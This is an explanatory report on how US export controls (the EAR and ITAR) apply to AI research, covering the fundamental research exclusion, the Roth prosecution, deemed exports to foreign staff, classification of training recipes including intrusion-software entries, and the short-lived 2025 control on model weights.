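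The files could be identical line for line and still be treated differently because, before the work began, one company gave up its right to keep the results secret. This gives a company with many foreign staff an odd incentive to commit firmly to publishing, since that makes the research easier to share internally. Keeping the option of secrecy brings the results under the EAR from the start.

### The narrower ITAR provision

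The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) limits the ITAR exclusion to fundamental research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so companies and foreign universities cannot use it for their own research. Even at an American university, research loses the exclusion if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work under specific controls on access and dissemination.

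Interpretations of the ITAR also differ on unpublished results. The regulations place fundamental research inside the definition of "public domain", which begins with information that is published and generally accessible. The University of South Florida takes this to mean that unpublished results may need approval for public release from the responsible government agency before they count as public domain. AUECO, an association of university export control officers, reports a common interpretation that research results are excluded from export controls because the definition names fundamental research. The wording partly supports both readings, since the clause on research refers to information that is "ordinarily" published.

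| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the research | Anyone who meets the definition, including a company | Accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States |
| Unpublished results | Excluded if the researchers are free to publish | Disputed |
| Research that a company keeps proprietary | Not excluded | Not excluded |

### *United States v. Roth*

The standard example of research outside the exclusion is a criminal case under the ITAR. John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, or ionised gas. He also held a minority stake in Atmospheric Glow Technologies, according to the appeals court's opinion in the case, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (Martin, 2011). The Air Force hired the company to develop plasma devices to help control small military drones in flight, and Roth worked on the project as a consultant.

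Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. The Air Force identified several kinds of technical report as controlled, and the contract and subcontract incorporated regulations that barred foreign nationals from the project. Roth nevertheless proposed a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, as one of his two assistants. The company first arranged for Dai to work at the university without access to the controlled data, but Dai later gained access to weekly reports. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to a test device built for the project.

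When Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, a university administrator sent Roth to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad.

In May 2006, Roth travelled to China to lecture. He took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with other project reports, and a laptop holding a related proposal to a Pentagon research agency. The proposal contained controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the files on the drive or laptop during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

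A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of one count of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one count of wire fraud. He appealed on three grounds, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected all of them in January 2011:

- Roth argued that the data were not defence articles because the planned tests would use a commercial aircraft. The court held that the ITAR cover every stage of such a project, and the final aim was to put the devices on military drones.
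- He argued that the jury instructions on wilfulness were wrong. The court held that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. It did not have to prove he knew the items were on the United States Munitions List, the ITAR's list of defence articles.
- He argued that he had not knowingly exported the proposal, since he never opened the file. The court found enough evidence that he knew it contained controlled information.

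Roth had already published on plasma, including a paper with one of the company's principals on how plasma devices affect airflow. Those publications made the general science public, but the project's data remained unpublished and belonged to a restricted military contract. A professor who consults on a similar contract to train an AI agent for a drone would face the same problem, even if the reinforcement learning method appears in textbooks.

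Roth did not rely on the fundamental research provision in his appeal, so the decision offers little help with close cases. For instance, it does not settle how long a sponsor's review can last or when an unpublished result counts as public domain.

### Proposals to narrow or defend the exclusion

The most active dispute since 2025 has been over conditions on federal research money, and most of the measures apply across scientific fields. They do not change the wording of section 734.8, but they affect who can take part in the research it covers.

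The House Select Committee on China has pressed for restrictions on research with China since at least 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panels Call for More Guardrails on Research With China* (2024), it and another House committee wanted to ban all research collaboration with the highest-risk Chinese entities, including military laboratories. They also wanted to block ties with a wider group of entities in dual-use, critical or emerging technology.

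The House Select Committee on China mainly argues that openness is not reciprocal. Its 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, identified about 1,400 papers published in two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved collaboration with Chinese entities. Just over half involved institutions linked to China's defence research and industrial base. These figures show that such collaboration was common, but they are weak evidence of how much useful knowledge was transferred. A shared byline does not show how closely the authors worked together, and an author may have changed employer between doing the research and publishing it.

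Universities object mainly that the proposals are too broad and duplicate existing measures. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*, updated in February 2026, lists security measures that universities and agencies have already adopted and urges Congress not to add unnecessary ones. In comments on a proposed procurement rule for controlled unclassified information, AAU and four other associations asked for consistent exclusions for fundamental research. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that overly broad controls would disrupt work at American universities, and suggests clear criteria aimed at core models and dangerous uses.

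Congress has so far adopted a limited version of the restrictions. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 barred Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with entities on the Section 1286 list, which names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk. The 2026 act extended the limit, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. Congress left out the SAFE Research Act, which AIP describes as a ban on federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities. The American Physical Society and university groups opposed that bill.

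Another failed amendment would have come closer to an export control on researchers. According to Mayer Brown, it would have required universities with Pentagon funding for research related to controlled dual-use items to track certain researchers after they left. The universities would have had to tell the Commerce Department about any later work those researchers did with designated foreign entities.

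Two further measures were still proposals as of the latest reports. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would bar federal funding for fundamental research with a broad class of Chinese and other listed institutions. In March 2026, Mayer Brown listed it among the bills to watch. The Senate text of the 2027 defence act, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would extend the existing limit on research collaboration and write the Pentagon's research security programme into statute. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

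Agencies have gone further without waiting for Congress. The Pentagon's policy for fundamental research awards now prohibits collaboration with any entity on a United States restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). In July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a similar policy for its grants. *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that the Pentagon had added some of China's most prominent universities to its research blacklist and cited experts who expected the change to harm American research.

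The Pentagon has also started to enforce its rules. In October, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that it had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. According to a department announcement relayed by Newsroom America, all 30 cut ties with foreign entities of concern, taking more than 80 termination-related actions in total.

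These funding conditions could affect the export exclusion indirectly. Section 734.8 lists limits on the participation of non-citizens "or other categories of persons" as an example of a specific national security control. A ban on working with listed institutions might count as such a control. If so, a team's results would still be outside the EAR as long as the team obeyed the ban and remained free to publish. A team that broke the ban could lose the exclusion as well as the grant.

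The conditions do not stop a researcher at a listed Chinese university from reading the published paper. They also do not bind an AI company that takes no federal money. The ordinary test in section 734.8 still applies to that company's unpublished research.

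## When is sharing know-how with a foreign colleague an export?

A company that keeps its training methods secret cannot use the exclusions for published information or fundamental research, so it has to consider which staff may see the methods. Showing them to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export to that colleague's country. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule is justified because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get access to sensitive technical information.

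Many deemed exports need no licence. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023), an employer has to apply for one only if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a licence. If a company shows a French engineer an unpublished training script that has no entry on the control list, it has made a deemed export but would rarely need a licence.

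### Who is a foreign person, and of which country?

A foreign person is anyone who is not a United States citizen, a permanent resident or a "protected individual", a category that includes many refugees and people granted asylum. A student or engineer on a temporary visa is a foreign person, no matter how long they have lived in the country. Once they receive a green card, they stop being a foreign person, and an employer can share controlled technology with them without making a deemed export.

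The licence requirement depends on which country the know-how is treated as being exported to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) uses the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Under the stricter ITAR, the State Department treats a release of technical data as an export to every country where the person holds, or has ever held, citizenship or permanent residency, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. An employee who was a Chinese citizen before becoming a Canadian one can therefore count as Canadian under the Bureau's rule and as both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR.

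| Person working in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Former Chinese citizen who later became Canadian, on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Iranian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Germany, on a work visa | Germany | Iran and Germany |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None | None |

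The most recent status counts even when it makes a licence harder to get. A German who later takes Russian citizenship is treated as Russian. The regulation is the binding text and is more specific than BIS's web page *Deemed Exports*, which refers to the person's "country or countries of nationality" and so could suggest that every nationality counts.

Permanent residency is harder to establish than citizenship because countries define it differently. During the 2016 revision, four commenters raised problems with the deemed export rule, particularly this one. Two of them suggested using "legal residency" or adding criteria to the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the comments had merit but considered the issues too complex to resolve in that revision.

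### What counts as a release?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) covers both inspection and exchanges in speech or writing.

Before 2016, the rules referred to foreign nationals' "visual inspection" of American equipment and facilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped that phrase because someone can see a machine without learning how to build it. Under the new wording, inspection can involve hearing or touch as well as sight, but it must reveal the technology. A colleague who reads the reward function line by line has received source code, but a visitor who walks past a screen of training code probably has not.

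BIS also stated that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. If a company gives a foreign engineer permission to open a repository of controlled code, but the engineer never opens it, the company has not made a deemed export. A release occurs if the engineer opens the code and reads it. Three commenters wanted the regulation to specify that only actual access counts, but BIS thought the text was already clear.

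The engineer may also be responsible for the release. BIS explained that someone who uses a password to transfer controlled technology can be liable without knowing that it was controlled, unlike someone who only hands over a password.

A person can release technology without sharing a document. In 2015, BIS proposed a separate clause for Americans abroad who reveal technology to foreigners by using knowledge acquired in the United States. It left the clause out of the final rule because the provisions on inspection and on oral and written exchanges already covered such cases. An American engineer who joins a laboratory in Abu Dhabi and explains a former employer's unpublished training methods can therefore release technology from memory.

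The deemed export rule excludes object code, but this is of limited help to AI developers. Researchers write much of their training code in Python, which people usually share and run as readable source code.

### Is staff access to model weights a release?

The main support for treating staff access to weights as a release is the Harvard Law Review essay. It relies on Rozenshtein's view that weights are technology, so the two are not independent opinions. Neither checks the conclusion against the requirement that an inspection must reveal something.

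That requirement supports one argument on the other side. An employee who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers and learns almost nothing about how the model works or how the company trained it. Looking at the numbers may therefore not reveal technology, just as looking at a machine does not necessarily reveal it.

Section 734.13 defines a deemed export as "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code, and BIS kept "otherwise transferring" in 2016 to show that releases are only one kind of transfer. On that reading, giving a foreign employee a copy of the weights is a deemed export, whether or not anyone can understand them. But the paragraph that assigns a country to each deemed export mentions only releases, so the wording is not conclusive.

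Another argument compares weights to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes. Both are usable by machines and nearly unreadable to people. The comparison is imperfect because object code is translated from a program that someone wrote, whereas weights come from training and have no readable original. The exclusion also covers only object code, so if weights are technology, as BIS assumed in its short-lived 2025 entry, their resemblance to object code does not exempt them.

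The type of access probably also matters. The case for a deemed export is strongest when an employee can download the weights and take them away. It is weaker when the employee can start a training run on the company's computers but cannot copy the weights. An employee who can only send prompts to the model has much the same access as a customer. Whether that access is a release is a separate dispute, which became public with the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic.

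### What may a foreign student see?

The deemed export rule does not apply to information outside the EAR, whatever the recipient's nationality. Suppose a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa joins an American university group that trains AI agents and also works with a company.

| Material | Can showing it to the student be a deemed export? |
|---|---|
| Published papers, public code and open weights | No |
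| Lectures and laboratory exercises in a catalogue course | No |
| An unpublished reward function that the group wrote and is free to publish | No |
| Unpublished source code for a simulator, lent by the company in confidence | Yes |
| Training settings that the group discovered but agreed to keep secret | Yes |

The university must still check the classification and the Country Chart for the last two. If neither item is on the control list, the student can probably see them without a licence.

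The status of research inputs like the simulator was disputed in 2015, when BIS proposed a note stating that the information, equipment and software used to conduct fundamental research are not results of it unless they came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters objected that this arbitrarily narrowed fundamental research. BIS adopted a shorter note but kept the distinction between inputs and results.

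Controlled information is harder to separate from uncontrolled information in conversation than in files. A company engineer can explain a published training method to a foreign colleague because what the paper discloses is outside the EAR. But if the colleague asks why the method fails on longer tasks, the engineer might answer from the company's confidential records of failed runs. If that information is necessary to develop a model, it is technology subject to the EAR, and sharing it is a deemed export. The engineer may not notice the move from published to confidential information, and the company will usually have no record of it.

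Sharing know-how with a foreign colleague can also be an export under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), where the stakes are higher. In *United States v. Roth*, a professor gave foreign students access to data from a military project, although he had published on the underlying science.

### Foreign colleagues in other countries

A similar rule applies when a foreign organisation shares American technology with an employee from a third country. For example, if a laboratory in London lawfully holds controlled source code from an American partner, showing it to an Indian engineer on its staff can be a deemed reexport from Britain to India.

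In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security put its existing guidance on these cases into the regulations. If the laboratory is authorised to have the code, showing it to the engineer is not a deemed reexport when the United States would allow the code to be exported to the engineer's country without a licence or under a licence exception. Regular, permanent employees who are nationals only of certain close military allies of the United States also have an easier route, provided the release takes place entirely within those countries or the United States.

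Employees from elsewhere may qualify under further conditions, which involve screening and record-keeping. Some commenters objected to a requirement that employees have worked for the organisation for a year, but BIS kept all three requirements to reduce the risk of diversion.

### How employers comply

An employer that holds controlled technology usually writes a technology control plan. The plan sets out what is controlled, who may see it and how the organisation will keep it from everyone else, for instance with locked rooms, separate project folders and staff training. Access logs are especially useful for an AI company. Giving a foreign engineer permission to open a file of controlled code is not a release, but a release can occur when the engineer opens it, and a log can show that this never happened.

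An employer that uses Form I-129 to petition for a foreign worker in certain visa categories, including the H-1B for skilled workers, must certify that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR and state whether it needs a licence to release technology to that worker. If it does, it must withhold the technology until it has the licence. Students on ordinary student visas do not go through this petition, so a university needs another way to identify them before they join a restricted project.

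In 2023, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General listed the criminal penalties for export control violations as up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Administrative fines could reach $353,534 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and BIS could take away a company's export privileges.

Official oversight has been less consistent. The same alert reviews reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2002, GAO recommended that the Commerce Department monitor whether companies, universities and agencies complied with the security conditions in deemed export licences. In 2011, it found that the department still had no monitoring programme. In 2022, it reported that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of unauthorised deemed exports and other transfers of sensitive technology at universities. A senior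 BIS official said the department had since carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the inspector general did not verify this.

By the end of fiscal year 2023, BIS had also assigned special agents to work directly with 29 research universities, one for each, because their work gave them a higher risk profile, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

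### How long does a licence take?

Analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have compiled separate statistics on deemed export licences for 2018 to 2022. The more recent headline figures in BIS's annual reports cover all licence applications, so they give a laboratory only a rough idea of what to expect.

| | Fiscal year 2023 | Calendar year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
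| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days |

The 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. BIS notes that 62 days is well below the 90-day statutory benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews that year. Still, 62 days is a long time for an engineer to wait for access to code they were hired to improve.

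In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 85 per cent of applications, returned 13 per cent without action and denied 2 per cent. The denial rate may understate how often controls affect hiring, because an employer that expects a refusal may give the job to someone else or keep the foreign employee off the project instead of applying.

### Protection and its cost

The clearest official judgement on this trade-off came in October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of certain advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and related software and technology. BIS reviewed licence applications for the new control-list entries with a presumption of denial, but it exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports from the new licence requirement. An American chip company could therefore share the newly controlled technology with a Chinese engineer in California without the licence it would need to send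 the same technology to Shanghai.

BIS and the other agencies that reviewed the rule concluded that a deemed export requirement could damage American companies' innovation and technological leadership. This concern has a basis in ECRA, which directs the government to evaluate how controls affect that leadership and to avoid harming it. BIS officials also argued that companies already have good reason to protect their secrets, because a leak could threaten the business and lead to prosecution.

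The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned in an October 2023 alert that the exemption could let China's military obtain the technology. Without a licence application, BIS does not get the information it needs to assess whether a person is suitable to receive the technology. BIS relied partly on companies' internal controls and did not check whether they worked. The alert describes no case in which an exempted employee had leaked technology.

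BIS then asked the public about the exemption and decided to keep it. Most comments supported the exemption, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). Commenters said a licence requirement would interfere with recruiting skilled staff, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt project planning. These were predictions, and commenters who employ such staff would have an interest in making them.

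The inspector general did not dispute that decision, but objected that BIS had used the comments to justify having no plan for reducing the risk, although it had never asked the public about such a plan. BIS replied that companies vet employees, limit access and use nondisclosure agreements, and that BIS trains the industry on compliance. In August 2024, BIS agreed with a recommendation to take steps to prevent unauthorised releases, and planned more outreach to the companies concerned.

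The auditors also checked a sample of 76 from 17,801 approved license applications for exports to China over five years, and found none that BIS had approved contrary to the regulations. This is good evidence that officials followed the procedure when they received an application, but the sample didn't cover exempted releases, which required no application.

The exemption removes the licence requirement for sharing the technology inside the United States, but the employee still may not send it to China without authorisation. This restriction is hard to enforce once someone has learned a method and moved abroad. A licence requirement would let the government refuse access beforehand, but it would also delay or exclude many people who would never have passed anything on.

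In a 2024 rule that covered quantum technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on a separate licensing policy or procedure for quantum deemed exports and reexports. BIS has also changed the chip controls since the inspector general's report. In November 2026, it added licence requirements for advanced computing items and related software and technology going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If such a requirement applied to deemed exports, it would affect engineers from those countries who work in the United States.

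Rozenshtein expects a control on weights to affect mainly foreign staff at AI companies. When a company runs its model on its own servers, customers never receive the weights, so the control would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. In the short term, it could shut out some researchers needed to fix the security problems that worry the government. In the long term, he argues, it would make foreign talent much harder to recruit and threaten the American lead in AI. He gives no figures for the number of researchers affected, which would depend on how many have green cards and how many need direct access to the weights.

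## Is unpublished agent-training know-how controlled today?

A secret training method is usually subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but sharing it with a foreign person may not require a licence, because the Commerce Control List has no general entry for AI training methods. The list does have entries on narrower subjects, such as hacking tools, and these can apply to a method for training an agent in one of those subjects.

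### The computer category

An entry controlling general training methods would most naturally fall in Category 4 of the list, which covers computers. In August 2026, according to the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, no technology entry in that category covered a general method for training a model. The entries covered certain high-performance and quantum computers, computers for fingerprint equipment, intrusion software and a few related subjects.

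Entry 4D993 includes programs that automatically generate source code, but only if they work from data acquired online from external sensors described in the control list. A coding agent that writes a web application from a user's instructions does not work from such data, so this provision does not cover it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also put its short-lived entry for certain model weights, 4E091, in Category 4. The entry did not cover training methods, and BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

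The other nine categories cover subjects such as materials, sensors, navigation and propulsion. A general training method does not obviously fall under any of them, but a company training an agent to fly an aircraft would need to check.

An unpublished recipe for a general-purpose agent is therefore most likely EAR99, and would need a licence only in special cases, such as export to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use. Some of these restrictions depend on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, so an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out what a customer does can count as knowing it. BIS can also require a licence by letter, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026.

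### Advanced chips

Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain advanced AI chips, and 4D090 covers software specially designed to develop or produce those computers. Entry 4E001 covers the related technology, but for 4A090 computers it excludes "use" technology, which includes information on operating and maintaining them. An engineer's notes on dividing a training run among thousands of chips would mostly concern operation, so these entries probably do not cover such notes.

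The answer could be different for an agent trained to design such computers. If the agent counts as software specially designed for that purpose, it would fall under 4D090, and the technology for developing it under 4E001. The tasks and reference solutions in the training environment might also contain a chip company's controlled designs, which keep their own classification whatever the status of the training method.

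The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the chip controls in November 2026. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a United States arms embargo. One aim is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. The rule could leave a company without enough computing power to use a training recipe, but it does not add the recipe to the control list.

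### The 2020 control on geospatial software

BIS has previously listed one kind of AI training software. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) created entry 0D521 for software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds automatically. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The entry applied only to software that did all of the following:

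- It gave users a graphical interface for identifying objects such as vehicles or houses, so that they could extract positive and negative examples.
- It adjusted the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network to detect the object from those examples.
- It used the trained network to identify objects by matching their rotational patterns.

A program without the graphical interface was outside the entry, even if it trained an equally good network. The entry also covered only software. A written account of the same method would have counted as technology, and the corresponding technology entry was empty. The law firm Akin Gump (2020) noted that controls on this software were new to the EAR, and suggested that machine learning experts comment on matters such as the software's availability abroad.

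BIS placed the software in a temporary series of entries for items that offer a significant military or intelligence advantage or that warrant control for foreign policy reasons. According to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), the classification would last one year, and BIS could extend it to a total of three years. In the meantime, BIS would ask the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, to adopt the control. If the group did not, the software would become EAR99.

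The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the entry in January 2021 and again a year later. The last extension ran until 6 January 2023. The entry is still in the August 2026 list, but with that end date and no later extension, so the software is probably EAR99 now. Its presence there is weak evidence of a continuing control, because the same table also includes an epoxy whose classification was due to end in November 2016.

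### Intrusion software

The entries most likely to cover an agent-training recipe concern hacking tools. They date from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added cybersecurity items to its list, according to a 2021 Bureau of Industry and Security rule.

Under the EAR, intrusion software is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or modify data, or change how a program runs so that it executes instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and software reverse-engineering tools.

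The Category 4 entries cover the software and technology used to create or deploy intrusion software. Several of them could apply to different parts of the same training recipe:

| Entry | What it covers | Part of the recipe that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software | The finished agent |
| 4D001.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop 4D004 software | Training code, environments and reward programs |
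| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using 4D004 software | Settings, written methods and logs |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Notes or task descriptions that explain how to write it |

How these entries apply to an AI agent is uncertain. Under the prevailing view, an agent's weights are technology, while the program that runs the model and carries out its commands is software. Entry 4D004 covers only software, so it might apply to the program but not the weights. The weights could still fall under 4E001 if they count as technology for developing intrusion software.

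The words "specially designed" also limit the entries. BIS illustrates the term with a garage door opener, which could send a signal to an explosive charge but lacks the special properties of equipment made for that purpose, such as long range and advanced encoding. By analogy, a general coding agent is not specially designed to generate intrusion software just because it can write some on request. That argument would be much harder to make for an agent that a company trained by rewarding it for evading antivirus software. Some grounds for avoiding the "specially designed" label require documents from the time of development, such as design notes or marketing plans, so a laboratory's records could determine how BIS classifies its agent.

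Technology in 4E001.a and 4E001.c is under national security and anti-terrorism controls, so many exports need a licence unless an exception applies. One exception, ACE, is for cybersecurity items. It has its own eligibility criteria and is not available for a few countries under the heaviest restrictions.

The two technology entries do not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for handling it. Authorities can still check whether an exporter has complied with the entries.

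Suppose an American laboratory's agent finds a flaw in a German company's software. The exemption lets the laboratory explain to the company how an attacker would exploit the flaw, so that the company can fix it. It probably does not cover the agent's training recipe, because the company does not need the recipe to fix the flaw. The exemption also covers only technology, so if the agent is 4D004 software, the laboratory would need a licence or an exception to send it.

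### Agents for weapon systems

Training an agent to steer a missile could involve technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The simulator might contain the missile's real performance limits, the reward program might encode how the missile should approach a target, and logs of failed runs could reveal how engineers corrected its guidance.

Training can also generate technical data that no employee wrote. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR expert, questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data for at least one category of defence article. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate,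 so the tests are better evidence of a legal risk than of a military one. A laboratory that trains an agent to design weapons would be wise to review its logs for technical data, even if all the tasks came from public sources.

Military items that are not on the ITAR's Munitions List may fall under the EAR's "600 series", which includes items that were once under the ITAR. Exporters check these entries before the ordinary ones. An agent developed for military use is therefore not necessarily EAR99 just because the ITAR do not cover it.

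### A recipe for a computer-use agent

Suppose a company in Oregon develops a reinforcement learning recipe for an agent that operates ordinary office software with a mouse and keyboard. The recipe is unrelated to weapons, hacking or chip design. The company has not promised its researchers that they can publish, so the fundamental research exclusion does not apply at first. The table covers the recipe from an internal memo to private consulting.

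| Stage | Status | Provision | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | Subject to the EAR, probably EAR99. There is no export while only citizens and green-card holders in the United States read it | Section 734.3 and the control list | A commitment that lets the researchers publish could take the memo outside the EAR |
| A foreign employee in Oregon reads the reward code | A deemed export, probably with no licence requirement | Sections 734.13 and 734.15 | A new list entry or a letter from BIS could require a licence |
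| Talk at a closed meeting | Unpublished. The talk is an export if foreign persons attend, probably with no licence requirement | Sections 734.7 and 734.13 | The talk would count as published if the meeting were open to all technically qualified people and they could take notes |
| Draft sent to journal reviewers | Outside the EAR if the authors intend to publish it | Section 734.7 | Any attached settings that the company plans to keep secret remain subject to the EAR |
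| Public preprint | Outside the EAR | Section 734.7 | BIS could write a new exception into the regulations |
| Public code repository | Outside the EAR | Section 734.7, and section 742.15 for encryption | Terms that forbid users to pass the code on, or non-standard encryption without the required notice, could keep it subject to the EAR |
| Released weights | Outside the EAR | Section 734.7 | Terms that forbid users to pass the weights on could keep them subject to the EAR |
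| Private help to a foreign company | Outside the EAR if it only repeats published information. Unpublished technology is an export, probably with no licence requirement | Sections 734.7 and 734.13, and part 744 for restricted users and uses | A restricted customer, a prohibited use or a letter from BIS could require a licence |

The company probably needs no licence at any stage, so the exclusions make little immediate difference to this recipe. They would matter more if government policy changed. BIS could send the company a letter requiring a licence to share its unpublished settings. The information in the preprint is no longer subject to the EAR, so that requirement would not ordinarily apply to it.

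Private help is the hardest stage to classify because the engineer may mix public and unpublished information, as in a conversation with a foreign employee. Advice on adapting the recipe to a Brazilian customer's own accounting software may also be new technology, even if it builds entirely on public work.

The company would probably not need a licence to give this customer the advice. It would have to reassess that if it learned that the customer was working for a foreign military-intelligence agency, because the EAR restrict some exports for military-intelligence purposes even when the item is EAR99.

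### A recipe for agents that build intrusion tools

Suppose a security company in Virginia develops a recipe for agents that write and deliver intrusion software. Its clients use the agents to test their own defences. That purpose does not by itself exempt the recipe, because the entries contain no general exemption for security testing.

The company first checks the ITAR, which cover some military and intelligence software as well as software directly related to a defence article. If the ITAR do not apply, the agents and the recipe may fall under the Category 4 entries on intrusion software.

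| Stage | Computer-use recipe | Intrusion recipe |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign employee reads the unpublished method | Deemed export, probably with no licence requirement | Deemed export of listed technology. It may need a licence, depending on the employee's country and the exceptions available |
| Talk at a closed meeting with foreign attendees | Export, probably with no licence requirement | Export of listed technology, which may need a licence |
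| Draft sent to reviewers | Outside the EAR if the authors intend to publish it | Same |
| Public preprint and code | Outside the EAR | Same, if any encryption software meets the separate conditions |
| Private help based on unpublished records | Export, probably with no licence requirement | Export that may need a licence, unless it is vulnerability disclosure or incident response |

The two recipes have different licence requirements only while they are unpublished and not covered by the fundamental research exclusion. Section 734.7 has no exception for intrusion software, so the company could take the whole recipe outside the EAR by posting it on an open website. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, may still apply to the posting.

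The exemptions for security work can stop applying partway through a consulting conversation. If a client in Singapore is hacked, a consulting company can give the people handling the incident the information they need about how the attacker got in, because the technology entries do not apply to incident response. If the client then asks how to train its own intrusion agents, the company may need a licence to answer, because the question no longer concerns the incident.

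The company can classify parts of the recipe separately. Code that starts hundreds of simulated computers at once may be identical in both recipes, and is probably EAR99 if the company wrote it for agents in general. A reward program written to teach agents to evade detection is more likely to fall under 4D001.a. For items under national security controls, source code can be subject to both technology and software controls, so the company should check the reward program against both.

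## How did the 2025 diffusion rule treat model weights?

The Commerce Control List had an entry for the weights of advanced AI models, 4E091, from January 2025 to November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. BIS added the entry through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. Much of the rule concerned advanced chips. It would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

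### Why BIS chose weights

In the rule's preamble, BIS argued that advanced models could do great harm by supporting cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance, and by helping people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons. It also argued that approved users could use them to help develop medicines, improve climate models and tutor students. BIS therefore wanted to let the most advanced models spread in stages and under security conditions, rather than keep them all inside the United States.

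BIS decided to control weights because other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish the basic architecture and supporting code, and competitors may be able to reverse-engineer any that are kept secret. However, the code produces meaningless output until someone trains the model, and training the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips and at least several months. A hostile country with the code but neither the weights nor the chips could not use the model. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks.

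This argument holds only while the chips are hard to get, so the rule controlled chips and weights together.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are the model's weights, and operations are training calculations such as additions and multiplications. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for capability because, for a given architecture, more computation generally produces a better model. The agency said it would consider better measures if they became available.

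BIS considered a lower threshold pointless, because models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities much easier.

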